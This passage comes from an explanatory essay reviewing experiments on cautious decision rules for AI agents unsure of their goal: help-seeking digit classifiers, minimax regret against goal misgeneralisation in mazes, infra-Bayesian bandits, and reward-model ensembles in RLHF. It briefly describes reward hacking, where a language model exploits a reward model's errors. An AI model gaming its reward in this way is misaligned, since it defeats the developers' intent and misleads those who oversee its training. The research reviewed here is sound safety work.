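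Mohammedalamen and colleagues also removed the help action and made higher digits carry a larger prize for a correct answer and a larger penalty for a wrong one. When the cautious agents saw clothes, they shifted toward low digits, which lowered the stakes even though no action was labelled safe. In a driving task, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training and on the road afterwards. The agents that averaged almost always drove at full speed, while the more cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles.

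The method failed when training data were scarce. With 1 percent of the digits and some noise in the rewards, greater caution didn't lead to more requests for help, because the networks hadn't learned that asking for help reliably earns a reward. The corridor agent is told that holding yields 0, but a real agent may have to learn which option is safe, and a worst-case rule can't favour that option until the agent has learned this.

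### Regret over environments

Minimax regret has been tested most directly against averaging in work on goal misgeneralisation, or learning the wrong goal. In one task from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a mouse in a maze earns a point for reaching some cheese. In training, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so a mouse that has only learned to go to that corner does almost as well as one that has learned to find the cheese.

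Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training mazes in which the cheese was not in the corner. A mouse trained for the highest average score on randomly drawn mazes kept heading for the corner until that share reached about 10 percent. The other methods choose mazes where the mouse's regret is high, and all of them succeeded at 1 percent. When the strongest of these methods could calculate regret exactly, it succeeded in all three of the study's tasks at every nonzero share it was tested on, down to 0.001 percent.

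Regret can rarely be calculated exactly. In a harder task with keys and chests, the same method had to estimate the best possible score from the best score so far. It did worse than training on random mazes because the agent seldom did well in the unusual mazes, so the method underestimated regret there. An agent with several translations of its goal would have a similar problem if it couldn't work out the best plan under each one.

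The study also trained agents on the mazes with the lowest scores. In about 80 percent of these mazes, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese, compared with 18 percent of ordinary mazes. The mouse didn't learn to perform well even in ordinary mazes. Dennis and colleagues chose regret over worst-case scores to avoid this problem.

However, the regret here ranges over mazes, not goals. Training always rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese, so the designers must already have decided that cheese is the goal. An agent in the corridor gets no such signal about the middle cell. The mouse also sees the whole maze, so some policy has no regret in any maze, whereas every policy in the corridor has a regret of at least 0.75 under some translation. The results support minimax regret as a way to find rare cases in which a known goal matters, but are much weaker evidence about how to choose between goals.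 Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest future work on goals that are unclear in those rare cases.

### A trap that may not be there

The theory behind infrafunctions has also led to a very simple working agent. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) give it two levers. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, that is all it has to learn. In a risky world, the better lever also has a small chance of losing 1,000.

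The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which lever is better, but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The agents it is compared with average over those two possibilities, using a prior probability of either 99 percent or 1 percent that the world is risky.

| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
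|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst case | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Averaging, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Averaging, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Worst case | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Averaging, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The worst-case agent avoids a disaster when the prior is badly wrong, but it gives up more than half of the available reward when the world is safe. The table omits the most natural alternative, an averaging agent with a moderate prior. The reported figures imply that each pull of the trapped lever loses about 9.6 on average, while avoiding the better lever in a safe world gives up 0.4 per pull. An averaging agent that knows which lever yields more should therefore avoid that lever if it puts a weight above 0.4/(0.4 + 9.6), or 4 percent, on a risky world. With equal weights, it would probably have been as cautious as the worst-case agent. The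 comparison shows the danger of a confident wrong prior more than any general advantage of maxmin.

In another test, one lever gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities may change at every step. The worst-case agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average of 0.4, however often the first gives more reward. Aryal and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that an opponent could be setting a trap, and they note that averaging with a uniform prior would also recommend the second lever. An agent unsure of its goal has less reason to fear a trap, since no one changes the correct translation in response to its choices.

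### Several objectives at once

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) tested something close to smooth ambiguity in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*. Their agents have one reward for finishing a job and another for leaving their surroundings undisturbed. Each agent applies a concave function to each reward and adds the results, as a smooth agent with equal weights does with its translations. One function is the exponential with $\theta=1$. Another uses the same exponential below zero and $\ln(1+u)$ above it.

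In the corridor with equal weights, an agent with the mixed function works 36 percent of the time when the gain from work is 3 and 56 percent of the time when the gain is 100, unlike the exponential agent, which works less as the gain rises.

The experiments used small grids and scored the agents on a measure they couldn't see, which included penalties for lasting damage. The table gives average scores over 5,000 training episodes. An agent using the threshold rule secures a minimum on the safety reward before it pursues the job.

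| Task | Plain sum | Exponential | Exponential below zero, logarithm above | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying bottles that can break | 1.48 | 4.08 | 6.54 | 1.81 |
| Carrying bottles that don't break | 28.76 | 16.35 | 27.99 | 27.09 |
| Passing through doors | −0.47 | −9.33 | 4.38 | 3.87 |
| Moving a box out of the way | −14.97 | 5.28 | −10.29 | 10.76 |

No rule performs best everywhere, and the units matter about as much as the rule. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the safety reward by 100, the plain sum's score rose from −14.97 to 10.86 in the box task and from 1.48 to 6.05 in the breakable bottles task. The mixed function's score in the bottles task fell from 6.54 to −3.49. A designer who saw only the original scores might blame averaging for a failure caused by scaling the safety reward too low.

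These agents have two real rewards, so neglecting either one always does harm. If an agent instead has several translations of one goal, a loss under a wrong translation harms nobody. A concave function is therefore easier to justify for several objectives than for rival translations of a single goal.

### Ensembles of reward models for language models

Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate a response. The language model may learn to exploit the network's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. One remedy is to train several reward models, treat each as a candidate reward function, and combine their scores.

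*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reviews direct comparisons of such rules. In 2024, Thomas Coste and colleagues took scores from several networks and compared using the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The two cautious rules reduced reward hacking. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the benefit was clearest when the human ratings used for training were noisy. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions but found that the networks can share mistakes. The lowest score could even do worse than the mean when the networks were few or too alike.

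Taking the lowest score protects against exploitation as long as at least one network doesn't overrate a bad response. Training more copies doesn't help if they all make the same error. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in 2022 that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to actual error, partly because all its members came from the same language model. Translations produced by a single method could be just as alike, and their agreement would then be poor evidence that an act is safe.

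Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula,

$$-\beta\ln E\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward that a randomly chosen network gives a response. This is the soft minimum of exponential smooth ambiguity, with $\theta=1/\beta$, so a very large $\beta$ gives the mean and a very small one the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula is exactly the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance.

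The variance rule can be a poor approximation when there are only a few distinct candidates. In the corridor with equal weights, the value of work under this rule is $x-2\theta x^2$. At $\theta=2$, full-time work scores −3, although its value is at least −1 under both translations. Hahami and colleagues point out the same problem, and add that a variance estimated from five networks typically has an error of about 71 percent.

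Smooth ambiguity applies $\phi$ to the expected utility of a whole policy. The formula here applies to each response separately, just as the lava robot took its minimum at each step, so a risk in one response can't offset the opposite risk in another.

### What the experimenters fixed in advance

In most of these tasks, the agent's model already includes the new situation, and only its value is unknown. One version of the lava task comes closer to translating a goal. The robot first classifies every cell as dirt, grass or target, then applies its candidate rewards. Lava has no category, so it is assigned to one of the existing ones, as the middle cell is under de Blanc's map. Both the cautious robot and the literal one did worse in this version. If a lava cell has been labelled a target, every candidate reward scores it as a target, so a cautious rule gives the robot little reason to avoid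 it. For an agent that changes its world model, the method that generates the translations may therefore matter more than the rule that chooses between them.

The true answer is also usually among the candidates. Brown and colleagues score their policies on the distribution of rewards that the agent inferred. Aryal and colleagues want agents that can cope when no hypothesis is correct, but the trap experiment always uses a world that the agent has considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work if no candidate comes close to the true reward. Their example is a robot that sees terrain only as colour values, because no simple weighting of those values is likely to express what the designer wants.

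All the tasks are small enough that a person can see what went wrong. Most have a few dozen cells or a single choice, and several of the methods require solving the whole planning problem exactly. The language model comparisons involve much larger systems, but they test errors in predicted ratings, not changes in what the model represents the world as containing.

The experimenters also set a common scale for reward. The 2,000 networks that judged digits all learned from the same rewards, so their estimates were in the same units. In the grid with red cells, every candidate reward function was a weighting of the same features, and the prior limited the size of the weights. An agent that writes its own translations of an old goal has no such common scale unless that goal supplies one.
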